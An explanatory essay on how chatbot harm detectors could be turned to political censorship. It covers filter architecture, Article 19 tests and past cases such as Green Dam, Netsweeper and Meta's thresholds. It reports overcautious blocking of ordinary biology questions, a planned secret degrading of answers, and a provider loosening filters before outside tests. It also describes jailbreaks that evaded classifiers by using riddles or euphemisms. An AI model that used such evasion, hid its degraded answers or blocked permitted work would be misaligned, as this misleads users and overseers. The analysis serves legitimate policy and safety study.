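# Repurposing AI Harm Detectors for Political Censorship

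## Harm detectors, and what it means to turn one to censorship

A harm detector is a component of an AI system that scores text for harmfulness so that the system can block, alter, log or report it. Companies that run chatbots build harm detectors against dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, child abuse and hate speech. But a detector flags whatever kind of text its makers trained it to flag, and someone could train one to flag criticism of a government. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argued that states and companies already misuse the wider family of methods for controlling how language models behave. Answering the narrower question of whether this is also true of harm detectors requires knowing where the detectors sit in an AI system and what a censor would have to change.

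### The path of a message

A chatbot can involve two organisations. The provider trains the language model and runs or releases it. The operator, such as a bank or a tax office, builds a service on that model and can configure its filters. When a provider offers its own chatbot, it is also the operator.

An input filter scores a user's message before the model answers, and it may check more than the message itself. On Claude Fable 5, a model that the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, the checks also cover stored memory, files and search results. Text the user never wrote can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

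The message then reaches the model, which developers have trained to refuse certain requests. This training sometimes fails, because people write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a set of jailbreaks on an Anthropic model. The model alone refused 14% of them, and adding filters on its input and output raised the refusal rate to over 95%.

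The output filter scores the answer while the model is still writing it. In Sharma and colleagues' version, the score changes with every token (a word or piece of a word) and estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a set limit. Attackers got past this filter by making the model write in riddles or call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Such answers look innocent when read without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question.

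The last step is the action taken when a detector flags something. In Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter blocks an answer by emptying the field that held it and sends nothing back to the model. By default, Fable 5 passes a flagged request to a less capable model and tells the user. Other actions don't appear on the user's screen. A 2024 version of Anthropic's retention rules let the company keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the detectors' scores for seven. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, reports attempts to upload child sexual abuse material. A flag may also just trigger a second detector that uses more compute. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second detector.

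### What is inside a detector

Some detectors are guard models, which are separate language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy on which content to flag. Sharma and colleagues wrote their policy as two lists, one of permitted content, such as "explaining high-school chemistry", and one of forbidden content, such as "purifying restricted chemicals". They then used a language model to write many example questions and answers for each list, and trained their filters on those labelled examples.

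Other detectors are model-native, meaning they form part of the chatbot's model or read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a very simple detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text resembles the examples labelled harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations, and Cunningham and colleagues use one to screen all traffic. Unlike a policy, a probe contains no written rules, and what it flags depends on how somebody labelled its training examples.

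Either kind produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into an action. In Google's worked example, an answer scores 0.95 out of 1 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.23 or less in the other three categories, so the filter blocks it as dangerous. The answer also has a "low" severity rating for hate speech. If the operator had chosen the strictest setting for hate speech, the filter would have blocked the same text on that ground too.

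### Four things a censor could change

Retargeting a harm detector means changing what it flags, or what happens after a flag, so that the detector serves a purpose other than its stated one. A censor can do this by changing the written policy, the training labels, the threshold for flagging, or the action a flag triggers.

Providers routinely rewrite their policies. In the weeks before August 2026, Anthropic redrafted its rules on biology, asked experts for comments, made new training data from the new rules and retrained the detector. The change narrowed the filter, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. A provider could follow the same steps with a rule against mocking the president, although only experiments could show how well the resulting detector would work.

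The labels used to train a detector can differ from the written policy. A provider could leave its published rule against incitement unchanged but have annotators mark calls for a strike as violations, and nobody reading the rule would notice. Changing labels normally takes access to the training process, which the provider has and most operators lack. A state can demand examples that suit its aims. Ball and Hackemann report that China's internet regulator does this by requiring sets of questions that models must decline.

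Operators can adjust a detector's thresholds. Google's *Safety settings* let an operator choose, for each category of harm, how probable the harm must be before the filter blocks. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* offers a similar choice by severity, separately for prompts and answers. Microsoft requires approval before an operator turns these filters off, but not before an operator sets them to their strictest level, so the check guards only against too little filtering. Lowering a threshold cannot make a detector cover a new subject, but it does block more content that resembles the old one, and a savage attack on a politician may well resemble harassment. What is refused can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes refusing a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

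Microsoft also lets operators attach blocklists, which block chosen words. An operator could use one to censor dissidents' names without changing the harm detector that runs beside it, so a chatbot's failure to respond when a name comes up doesn't prove that its detector was retargeted.

A provider can change what happens to flagged prompts without changing the detector. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to secretly give worse answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models. It dropped the secrecy a day later, after the protests described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), such prompts now trigger a switch to another model, and users of Anthropic's own apps are notified. Anthropic's stated reason for the filter was the risk of speeding up developers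 with weaker safeguards. The episode shows that a provider can quickly replace a hidden consequence with a visible one, and presumably the reverse.

States seldom train chatbots themselves, so they act through providers and operators, by law or by pressure. Ball and Hackemann expect some states to stretch the legal meaning of "harmful content" in the name of national security. A Canadian case unrelated to censorship shows pressure applied only to what a company does after its detector flags a user. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged a suspected mass shooter's account about eight months before the attack, and that the company banned the account without telling the police. OpenAI had already revised its rules on police referrals when it met Canadian ministers, and it promised further changes in a letter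 after the meeting. It will now report imminent and credible threats even when the user has named no target, means or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

A harm detector's logs could also be used against dissidents without anyone altering the detector. OpenAI (2026) gives user data to governments only under valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency involving danger to life. A less careful company could let records made for safety reach a prosecutor of dissidents.

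### When filtering is political censorship

Every filter suppresses something, so calling one censorship requires a test. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, provides one. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas, and it permits a restriction only if the restriction is set out in law, serves a listed aim (the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals), and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Suppressing political speech or information is political censorship if it fails this test.

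The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an authoritative reading of the article, requires a law restricting expression to be public and precise, and not to give the officials who apply it unlimited discretion. A list of forbidden topics that a ministry sends privately to a provider therefore fails, whatever is on it. The state must also show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and must use the least intrusive effective means.

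The treaty binds states, which must also protect people against private interference with their speech. A company that declines on its own initiative to write political flyers does not break the treaty. Ball and Hackemann therefore add a second kind of misuse: control that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it. Another option is to keep a single standard and ask whether the restriction would comply with the treaty if a state had ordered it. This test works tolerably for a general chatbot with millions of users, but badly for a bank's help-desk bot, which refuses political requests along with other off-topic ones, such as requests for recipes.

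Suppose a user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent. A statute against helping people make chemical weapons would provide a legal basis for withholding them, and the aim would be to protect security and the rights of others. The link between the instructions and the threat is about as direct as such links get. The filter may therefore withhold the instructions, but under the proportionality requirement the same argument does not justify blocking the history of gas warfare.

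Another user wants a flyer calling the head of state a vain failure who should resign. Blocking it is political censorship, even though there may well be a law against insulting the president and protecting reputation is one of the listed aims for restricting speech. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and political opposition, and that an insult to a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty. A flyer urging readers to attack the president would be a different case.

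A third user asks for a message falsely telling voters that polling has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. People who believe it lose their vote. The Committee accepts that states may restrict expression to protect the right to vote, but its examples are intimidation and coercion, and it warns against impeding political debate, including calls to boycott a non-compulsory vote. It also rejects general bans on erroneous opinion. That rule is close to this case but doesn't settle it, because a polling date is a fact rather than an opinion.

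Using a detector makes the case harder because the words alone do not show whether a message is harmful. Someone debunking the rumour has to repeat the false date, and a volunteer who spreads it may have honestly misread a notice. The true date also has to come from outside the text, most likely from the government. If that government has unlawfully postponed an election, a filter that enforces the official date will block the opposition's complaint. A narrow rule against knowingly false voting instructions would probably pass the test, particularly where showing the correct date beside the message would not be enough. A broad rule against "election misinformation" would probably fail, but a guard model could enforce either rule.

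### Over-caution and absorbed bias

A chatbot may refuse a political question because its filter misfired, even if nobody has retargeted it. Understanding AI found that in Fable 5's first week, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch to a weaker model. Anthropic had knowingly launched with almost all biology blocked, accepting false alarms so that it could release the model early. The block was deliberately broad, but its purpose was still the stated one, so this was over-caution rather than retargeting. The company later spent weeks exempting harmless uses, which supports this reading.

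Over-caution can still suppress political speech. For instance, a strict hate-speech setting might stop a journalist from quoting an extremist. Over-caution is also a convenient excuse for censorship. If a provider learns that its filter keeps catching opposition slogans and doesn't change it, the problem is no longer just a mistake.

A language model can also absorb bias from its training text. Where a state has censored that text, the model picks up the gaps and slants. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, which they trace to the Chinese government's influence over the available text. The developers need not have intended this, and no harm detector had to flag anything, because state censorship had shaped the text years before any filter was applied.

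Timing can help tell these cases apart. Ball and Hackemann describe a Financial Times report in which journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. Missing knowledge cannot explain the refusal, since the model had already written the answer. Something acted on the text afterwards, and Ball and Hackemann leave open whether it was a trained detector or a plain list of keywords.

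## The argument that safety detectors serve censors equally well

Ball and Hackemann base a general argument on the fact that a detector flags whatever its makers train it to flag. Their position paper takes its evidence from other people's reports. It is about alignment, the whole set of methods that make a model behave as somebody intends, including harm detectors.

### The premises

Ball and Hackemann start from the claim that alignment methods can serve any purpose. They quote a definition of alignment as making AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values", and point out that the methods don't guarantee that those intentions are good. Their claim is true of the training procedure but less true of a finished detector. A filter trained only on chemical synthesis is not trained to flag a satirical poem, so a censor who wants the poem blocked has to supply new rules or examples.

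Definitions of subversive speech may be hard to write because a slogan can become subversive overnight, whereas a method for making a nerve agent will be as dangerous next year as it is today. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reviews research suggesting that language models classify text less well when the categories are underspecified. Vague bans suit censors because people who are unsure what is forbidden avoid anything close to it, but a detector needs someone to specify what is forbidden. "Equally well" is therefore too strong, at least for censorship that relies on this uncertainty.

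The argument's next step is that whoever chooses the values controls the result. In practice, that control can be imprecise. Ball and Hackemann report that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, after being instructed to be more "politically incorrect", also praised Hitler. A detector that only blocks or passes text cannot fail this way. Its errors are misses and false alarms, which a censor can tolerate more easily.

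Ball and Hackemann also hold that a more accurate detector makes a more effective censor. The best support for this is probably that accurate detectors are harder to evade. Dissidents who write in code words use much the same trick as the attackers who passed off dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". But a crude keyword list may be enough for a censor who doesn't mind blocking innocent text. Accuracy matters more if a government wants to silence its critics while keeping chatbots useful to everyone else.

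The remaining premise is that a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, control the leading models and high costs keep rivals out. Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, voiced a related concern about digital platforms in June 2026, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*. Ball and Hackemann add that a provider that wants to sell in China must obey its censorship laws, and might apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid the cost of training regional versions.

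That last worry applies more to training than to detectors. A provider can run a filter in one country and not in another without changing the model, so it has little financial reason to impose one country's filter on the world.

### Where a censor could intervene

Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which a developer can control a model. The developer can filter the training text, shape the model in post-training (the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests), or control it at run time, while it is answering users. They rate each as follows.

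| | Training-data filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The initial training pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

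The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is fairly clear. A model whose training text never mentioned a massacre cannot describe it unless someone supplies the facts later. Creating this gap requires training a model from scratch, which few organisations can afford. Keyword filters can remove a named event from the training text, and trained classifiers can remove something as abstract as a viewpoint, so a harm detector could help a censor even at this stage.

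In post-training, a provider can recruit annotators who share its politics. It can also rewrite the principles that the model learns to follow, which takes less work than collecting new human judgements. The effect of either method persists in the model's weights, though jailbreaks may bypass it and further training may remove it.

A run-time filter hides the model's knowledge without removing it. Wang and Göksel write in *AI Alignment Is Censorship* that controls nearer the user cost less but are easier to evade. They also point out that developers train new models on text written by older ones, so a gap in one generation's knowledge can pass to the next.

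Run-time controls are superficial, which can be useful to a censor. Ball and Hackemann note that someone can install, alter or remove such a control without retraining the model, which makes it easy to adapt to scrutiny. A provider could loosen a political filter the week before an outside test and tighten it again afterwards.

The run-time column covers very different methods. A provider can edit a system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, in minutes, but a guard model has to be trained first. A linear probe needs the model's activations, which an operator who rents the model over the internet usually won't have, so "easy" describes the provider's position better than the operator's.

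### Whether all alignment is censorship

Wang, who researches digital surveillance and censorship, and Göksel, a language-model engineer, go further than Ball and Hackemann. They define censorship as the "intentional suppression of certain content" by states and corporations, and conclude that all alignment is censorship. They concede that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable", but object that the word "alignment" makes control sound benign and draws attention away from the companies and states that exercise it.

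Even on their definition, "all" is an exaggeration. A 2026 position paper summarised in Paper Notes' *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* finds at least three competing aims under the name of alignment. One is that models do their tasks reliably, and training a model to write code that runs, for example, doesn't suppress any particular content.

The test in Article 19 of the international covenant separates cases that the broad definition puts together. Wang and Göksel count withholding nerve-agent instructions as censorship, but the treaty permits that restriction. Their essay opens with an imagined chatbot that turns away someone in urgent need of abortion care because the request is illegal. Under Article 19, the state would also have to show that withholding the information was necessary and proportionate to a listed aim. A state-ordered filter against disputing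 the official account of a massacre would also be hard to justify. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the UN committee found in its General comment No. 34 that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty.

The essay also gives a real example that is harder to judge. In the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI's system prompt told ChatGPT to refuse general requests about voting procedures, including registration and polling places. A company might reasonably fear sending voters to the wrong place. But a state that ordered the same refusal would have struggled to explain why it wasn't enough to direct voters to an official source.

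Applying the test requires judging what is necessary, and people who distrust whoever judges may prefer the broader definition, which counts every deliberate refusal as censorship. But under that definition, a retargeted detector can't be distinguished from one used for its stated purpose.

### Objections to the argument

Someone who accepts the premises might want alignment research to stop, a view Ball and Hackemann set out in libertarian terms. People can draft radical pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect each document. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs that let people in repressive states reach blocked websites. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because badly aligned chatbots have featured in reported suicides, because criminals and terrorists could exploit unprotected models, and because the stakes rise as AI systems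 act with less supervision. Jailbreaks are also becoming less reliable as insurance because filters like Anthropic's catch more of them.

Other critics think the danger is exaggerated because governments have other tools. They can ban a model outright, and China does not allow Western ones. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that Chinese services such as WeChat spent years refining their own blocking techniques. Ball and Hackemann record the point about bans without answering it. But a filter lets a country remove unwelcome answers without losing everything else the model can do, as it would under a ban. A government that bans foreign models also still needs a way to control domestic ones. The objection shows that censors can manage without harm detectors, but they might still manage better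 with them.

Another objection is that courts and constitutions restrain democratic governments. Ball and Hackemann reply that such restraint requires a strong rule of law and a state able to check what models do, including foreign models. They think the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a private company that slants its own model. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case, and a user who receives a routine refusal may not suspect they have grounds for one.

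### What a safety detector adds

Ball and Hackemann do not discuss the most damaging objection, which is that a censor may have little need for safety research because any capable language model can classify political speech if asked.

The evidence on classification mostly supports this objection. Haman tested 59 models on 1,000 artificial social-media posts about academic research, some of them sarcastic. The best cheap models matched the reference labels about 97–99% of the time, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. The posts were not political, and Haman kept only those on which three stronger models agreed, so the test excluded the ambiguous posts that a censor would find hardest to classify. But Haman also cites a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, labelled political Twitter messages more accurately than either experts or crowd workers. In another study, models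 trained on GPT-4's labels for political text did about as well as models trained on human labels. A censor could use that method to build a small, fast political filter without using anything made by a safety team.

Someone may already be using AI for censorship in a similar way. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of uncertain origin, which has 133,000 items and includes prompts telling a language model how to rank sensitive content.

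One small model that can run on a local computer matched only 4% of the labels on the hardest sarcastic posts, which is a problem for anyone policing satire. The studies Haman reviews also report poor results in languages with little training data. These weaknesses limit how well a censor can recognise its targets, and an existing chemical-weapons filter would not fix them.

If recognition is already easy, a safety detector has to contribute something else. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a study of political censorship in language models, distinguishes detecting a concept from the step that connects detection to behaviour. The distinction is also useful for separate filters, because a label has no effect until some system acts on it.

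Safety engineers have already built detectors that sit in the path of every request and can block, log or divert it, and staff know how to tune them. A government that wants a political filter can ask a company to add a rule to this working system, which is a smaller demand than asking it to build one. The filter would also be cheap to run. At $5 per 50,000 posts, screening a billion short messages with a general model would cost $100,000. A linear probe would add almost nothing to the bill.

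The legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, shows how installing a tool can change a political decision without changing anyone's opinions. Suppose 20% of voters want no street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose 30% of each pro-camera group also object to the cost. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. Plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the cameras are up, their cost is no longer an objection, and 60% vote to add face recognition.

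A harm detector could play the same role as the cameras. The comparison is limited because a company's managers or a ministry may make the decision without a vote. It also holds only to the extent that the detector saves the censor real money or trouble. Because classification is so cheap, most of the saving must come from the surrounding system and the experience of running it.

Harm detectors also have a purpose that most people accept. Yang (2024), in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, analysed about 28 million censored Chinese posts and found that a substantial number were non-political. In survey experiments summarised in *Censoring the Small Stuff*, people in China who learned that the authorities removed both political and non-political content supported censorship more than those who heard only about political removals. A filter that mostly blocks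 fraud and bomb recipes might similarly make people more tolerant of its few political rules, though these experiments did not involve chatbots.

In *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false* (2025), an intervention made American college students less willing to censor controversial speakers by weakening their belief that the speakers' ideas were harmful and false. Calling an opinion harmful may therefore win support for suppressing it, but it does not change the legal test. According to a June 2026 joint declaration published by the OSCE (2026), a regional security organisation, even limits on what children may read online must pass the covenant's test.

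The last advantage is concealment. A political refusal can use the same wording as a safety refusal, and users cannot compare the rules behind them. Pan, Xu and Xu studied a similar tactic in criminal law in *Disguised Repression*. In a 2022 survey experiment with 1,065 people in China, respondents were less willing to support a dissident charged with a non-political crime than one charged over political activity, and more likely to see the dissident as immoral. The effect may be weaker for filters, because a blocked chatbot answer does not damage a named person's reputation as prosecution does. But Pan and colleagues also cite research in which visible censorship drew attention to what the censor wanted hidden, and a refusal that looks like ordinary caution avoids that problem.

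The objection therefore refutes the claim that safety research teaches censors to recognise dissent, but it is much weaker against the claim that safety systems give them a convenient place to act against it.

### Narrow and broad detectors

Confining a detector to one hazard should offer only partial protection if a censor gains mostly from the surrounding system. Lowering the threshold of a classifier trained solely on chemical weapons would only block more chemistry. A censor who wanted to block criticism of the government would have to write a new policy, collect new examples and retrain the classifier, which amounts to making another detector. Staff would notice, and the change would be hard to pass off as an adjustment.

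A detector for broad "harm" already covers material close to politics, such as harassment, hate and incitement. Small changes to its labels or threshold can make it flag angry but lawful speech while its stated purpose stays the same. Loose rules can have the same effect even without a censor. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) cites a February 2024 review of six leading AI systems, which found that broad and vague company policies often led to undue restrictions on speech and access to information.

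A narrow detector is thus harder to repurpose for censorship, and its misuse is easier to spot. Volokh proposed a similar remedy for the cameras, which was to buy equipment that is incompatible with face recognition. The remedy is weaker for software. Anthropic redrafted and retrained its biology filter within weeks. A company that can do this can also add a political detector beside its chemical one, using the same traffic, logs and blocking mechanism. Narrowness offers even less protection when a guard model takes its policy as written instructions, since the operator may be able to replace the text without retraining anything. Experiments are needed to establish how much extra work a narrow detector makes for a censor. A fair test would have one team adapt a narrow detector and a broad one to catch the same political speech, and measure the examples and hours each needed.

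### From possibility to frequency

This reasoning cannot establish how often anyone retargets a harm detector, because a tool can suit censors without their using it. Many would-be censors may need only a keyword list or a phone call to the provider. Ball and Hackemann give real cases, but they chose them to illustrate misuse of alignment in general, and several involve other methods. Grok's shift apparently came from its system prompt, China's mandatory refusal sets act on the model's training, and a keyword list may have produced Yi-large's refusal.

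Counting cases would also require a way to recognise them, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that researchers lack systematic methods for telling legitimate safety refusals from politically motivated ones. Filters can also narrow. When The Future of Free Speech repeated its review in April 2025, it found that some models had become more open.

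## Earlier filters whose targets were widened

Filters for websites and social media are much older than chatbots, and several that were meant to prevent one kind of harm ended up blocking political speech. A filter's maker can include political targets from the start without saying so, a customer can switch them on, a legislature can add them by law, or a company can make an existing filter stricter for one group of people.

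### Green Dam

In May 2009 China's industry ministry ordered computer makers to supply a filtering program called Green Dam Youth Escort with every computer sold in mainland China after 1 July. The stated purpose was to keep harmful information from "influencing and poisoning young people", according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China in *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009). The founder of Jinhui, the company behind the program, told the Wall Street Journal that the program's list of blocked sites would be limited to pornography.

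Researchers at the University of Michigan analyzed Green Dam within days of the first press reports. In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) report that they decrypted its word lists and found political phrases among the obscenities, including references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. An unencrypted file named FalunWord.lib appeared to contain another list. When Green Dam detected a banned phrase, it closed the program the user was typing in.

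Green Dam's political filter was separate from its filter for pornographic images. The image filter reportedly looked for nudity by measuring how much of an image was skin-coloured, which doesn't help find dissent. In tests reported in *China's Green Dam*, an OpenNet Initiative bulletin by university researchers, political and religious blocking ran under a setting labelled "language processing", while pornography had its own menu. Li, Chan and colleagues credit Jinhui with the image filter and attribute the text filter, less certainly, to a second firm. The political filter was therefore added alongside the nudity detector, not adapted from it, and shared its installer, logs and update channel.

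A June update showed that the two parts could work independently. It disabled blacklists that the makers had apparently copied from CyberSitter, an American filter. The OpenNet Initiative's testers could then open every result on the first page of a Google search for "sex", and a program sold as child protection was left blocking only political and religious sites. The testers thought the change was probably a mistake, but users who had turned on automatic updates could have received it without noticing.

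In polls on four Chinese web portals, more than four in five respondents said they would not use Green Dam or would uninstall it, and US officials asked China to revoke the order. The ministry postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect. By September the minister was calling the universal requirement "a misunderstanding", according to the OpenNet Initiative's *China Drops Green Dam Web Filtering System* (2009), though schools and internet cafes still had to install the program. *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009) reports that by October some of them had removed it or never had it.

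Outsiders could decrypt Green Dam's word list and expose what it blocked because the software ran on users' own computers. A chatbot's filter usually runs on a company's servers, which outside researchers can't access.

### Netsweeper

Netsweeper, a Canadian company, sells web filters to schools, businesses and internet providers as protection against malicious or inappropriate content. Its software sorts web pages into categories, and customers choose which categories to block. Many are ordinary safety categories, such as pornography, viruses and hate speech. In 2018 the list also included "Political", "Religion" and "General News", and customers could add other addresses to block, so a state that bought the filter could censor the press without modifying the software.

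For *Planet Netsweeper* (2018), Dalek, Gill and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, scanned every address on the internet for responses typical of Netsweeper's filtering software. Combining the scans with data from tests that volunteers had run inside various countries, they found the software in 30 countries and examined ten closely. In all ten, large internet providers were using it to block content that human rights law protects, such as political campaigns in the United Arab Emirates and media sites in Yemen. Lantern, a collection of research summaries, describes a 2013 study that found another filter, McAfee's SmartFilter, blocking similar material in the Emirates.

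Yemen's main internet provider had earlier used a filter from another company, Websense. Websense withdrew its service because its policies forbade government-mandated censorship, and the provider switched to Netsweeper. In September 2014, Houthi rebels captured the capital and took control of the provider, inheriting a working filter from the government they drove out. A year later, Citizen Lab found that the filter was blocking critical political content, independent media and every address ending in Israel's ".il".

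Netsweeper defended itself in 2018 by saying it could not stop a customer from "manually overriding its software". That is a fair defence for blocklists that customers made themselves, but Dalek and colleagues pointed out that some of the blocking used categories Netsweeper had defined. One, called "Alternative Lifestyles", seemed to exist largely to block non-pornographic LGBTQ sites. After a campaign by rights groups, Netsweeper said it had dropped the category in December 2018. When asked whether customers could still block the same sites themselves, its technology chief replied that the company "cannot control how a person uses the tool", according to VICE's *Canadian Internet Filtering Company Says It's Stopped 'Alternative Lifestyles' Censorship*.

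The filter also blocked sites it had apparently misclassified as pornography. A study of six countries, described in Gay Times' *Invisible and silenced* (2023), found that their governments also relied partly on laws against pornography to justify blocking LGBTIQ websites.

Netsweeper is a less clear case of a filter whose purpose was widened. Bahrain's telecoms regulator chose it through a public tender for a "national website filtering solution", so political blocking may have been the plan from the beginning. The case is better evidence about the product's design, which let anyone who controlled the network choose new targets from a menu. An operator who can write a guard model's policy is in roughly the same position.

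### Russia's blacklist

Russia openly widened its filter through legislation. In November 2012 it began keeping a national register of banned web pages under Federal Law 139-FZ, which supporters presented as a way to protect children. The register at first covered sexual images of children, information on making and using drugs, and methods of suicide. Officials could add such pages without going to court, and internet providers had to block them.

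A second law, passed in December 2013, let the Prosecutor General's office order sites blocked for extremism or for calls to join unauthorised protests, again without court approval. In March 2014 the authorities used it to block three opposition news sites, Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and EJ.ru, and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020) that blocking the three sites had violated freedom of expression.

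Russia's blacklist is the clearest example of scope creep among the older filters, and it resembles Volokh's street cameras. By 2013 Russia had a regulator that knew how to run a blacklist and providers that knew how to obey one, so a political blacklist was easier to add. The government might well have passed the second law without the first, since it had faced large street protests in 2011 and 2012 and controlled parliament comfortably.

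### Meta's threshold in October 2023

Meta uses automated systems on Facebook and Instagram to estimate how likely a comment is to break its rules. It generally hid a comment as hateful only when the estimate reached 80%. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, reported the change from internal documents, and US senator Elizabeth Warren set out the figures in a letter to Meta that December.

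Lowering the threshold required no change to the written rules, but it could hide many innocent comments. Comments scoring between 25% and 40% stayed visible elsewhere in the region but disappeared if they came from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were accurate, so that 30 of every 100 comments scored at 30% broke the rules, between 60% and 75% of those extra hidden comments would have been innocent.

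The scores may not have been accurate. Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson said the threshold was lower because more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. If the system gave low scores to real abuse in that dialect, a lower threshold would catch more of it. But a system that reads a dialect badly will also misjudge innocent comments, and a lower threshold hides more of those too.

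Meta also changed the systems that remove posts altogether. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, found that the company had lowered its thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, as graphic violence, hate speech, incitement or bullying. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023.

One of the Board's cases involved a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored it, behind a warning screen, only after the Board had selected the case. The Board thought the lower threshold might have made such mistakes worse. The lower threshold may not have affected this removal, because the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* reports that the classifiers had "a high confidence level"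 that the video broke the rules.

The Board judged Meta by the Article 19 test, which the company has voluntarily accepted as a guide. It agreed that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but found that it cannot justify a policy of erring towards removal when a post raises awareness of possible war crimes.

There is no good evidence here that Meta set out to silence political opinion, and it had used similar emergency measures during the US Capitol riot in January 2021. The change looks more like excessive caution applied to one population than retargeting.

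Outsiders also cannot measure how much lawful speech was lost. The Intercept (2024) reported that Meta told Warren it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in nine days, but declined to break the figure down by language. The public might never have learned of the 25% threshold without internal documents.

### Scanning on users' devices

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones before they went to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a hash of each photo, a short code that acts as a fingerprint, and compare it with the hashes of known child-abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple staff would review the flagged photos. Because the phone would do the matching, people called this client-side scanning.

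Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, who had already built a prototype of a similar system, warned in the Washington Post that month that such a system could easily be used for censorship. Their design did not depend on what the images showed, so a service could swap in a different list without its users knowing. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and twelve other computer scientists, added that scanning on the device exposes private files to searches even if the owner never sends them to anyone, and that the limit to child abuse material is a policy that a government can change.

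Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to add other material. It also planned to use only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, so that no single government could add an image such as a protest poster. The two-source rule is a real obstacle to secret additions, but it does much less against a public law requiring a second list. A company's promise to refuse is also weak in a country where refusing means leaving the market. I think the critics had the stronger case, though they showed only that there was a risk.

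Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year, one of its executives explained the decision with much the same argument critics had made, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to scanning for others.

The European Union is still arguing over a related law. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed rules against child sexual abuse that included on-device scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both now reject that scanning (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The remaining dispute is about private messages without such encryption. The Council prefers voluntary scanning by companies, while Parliament wants surveillance to be targeted and approved by a judge (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr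 Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December 2026, but six days earlier they had still not settled important points (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

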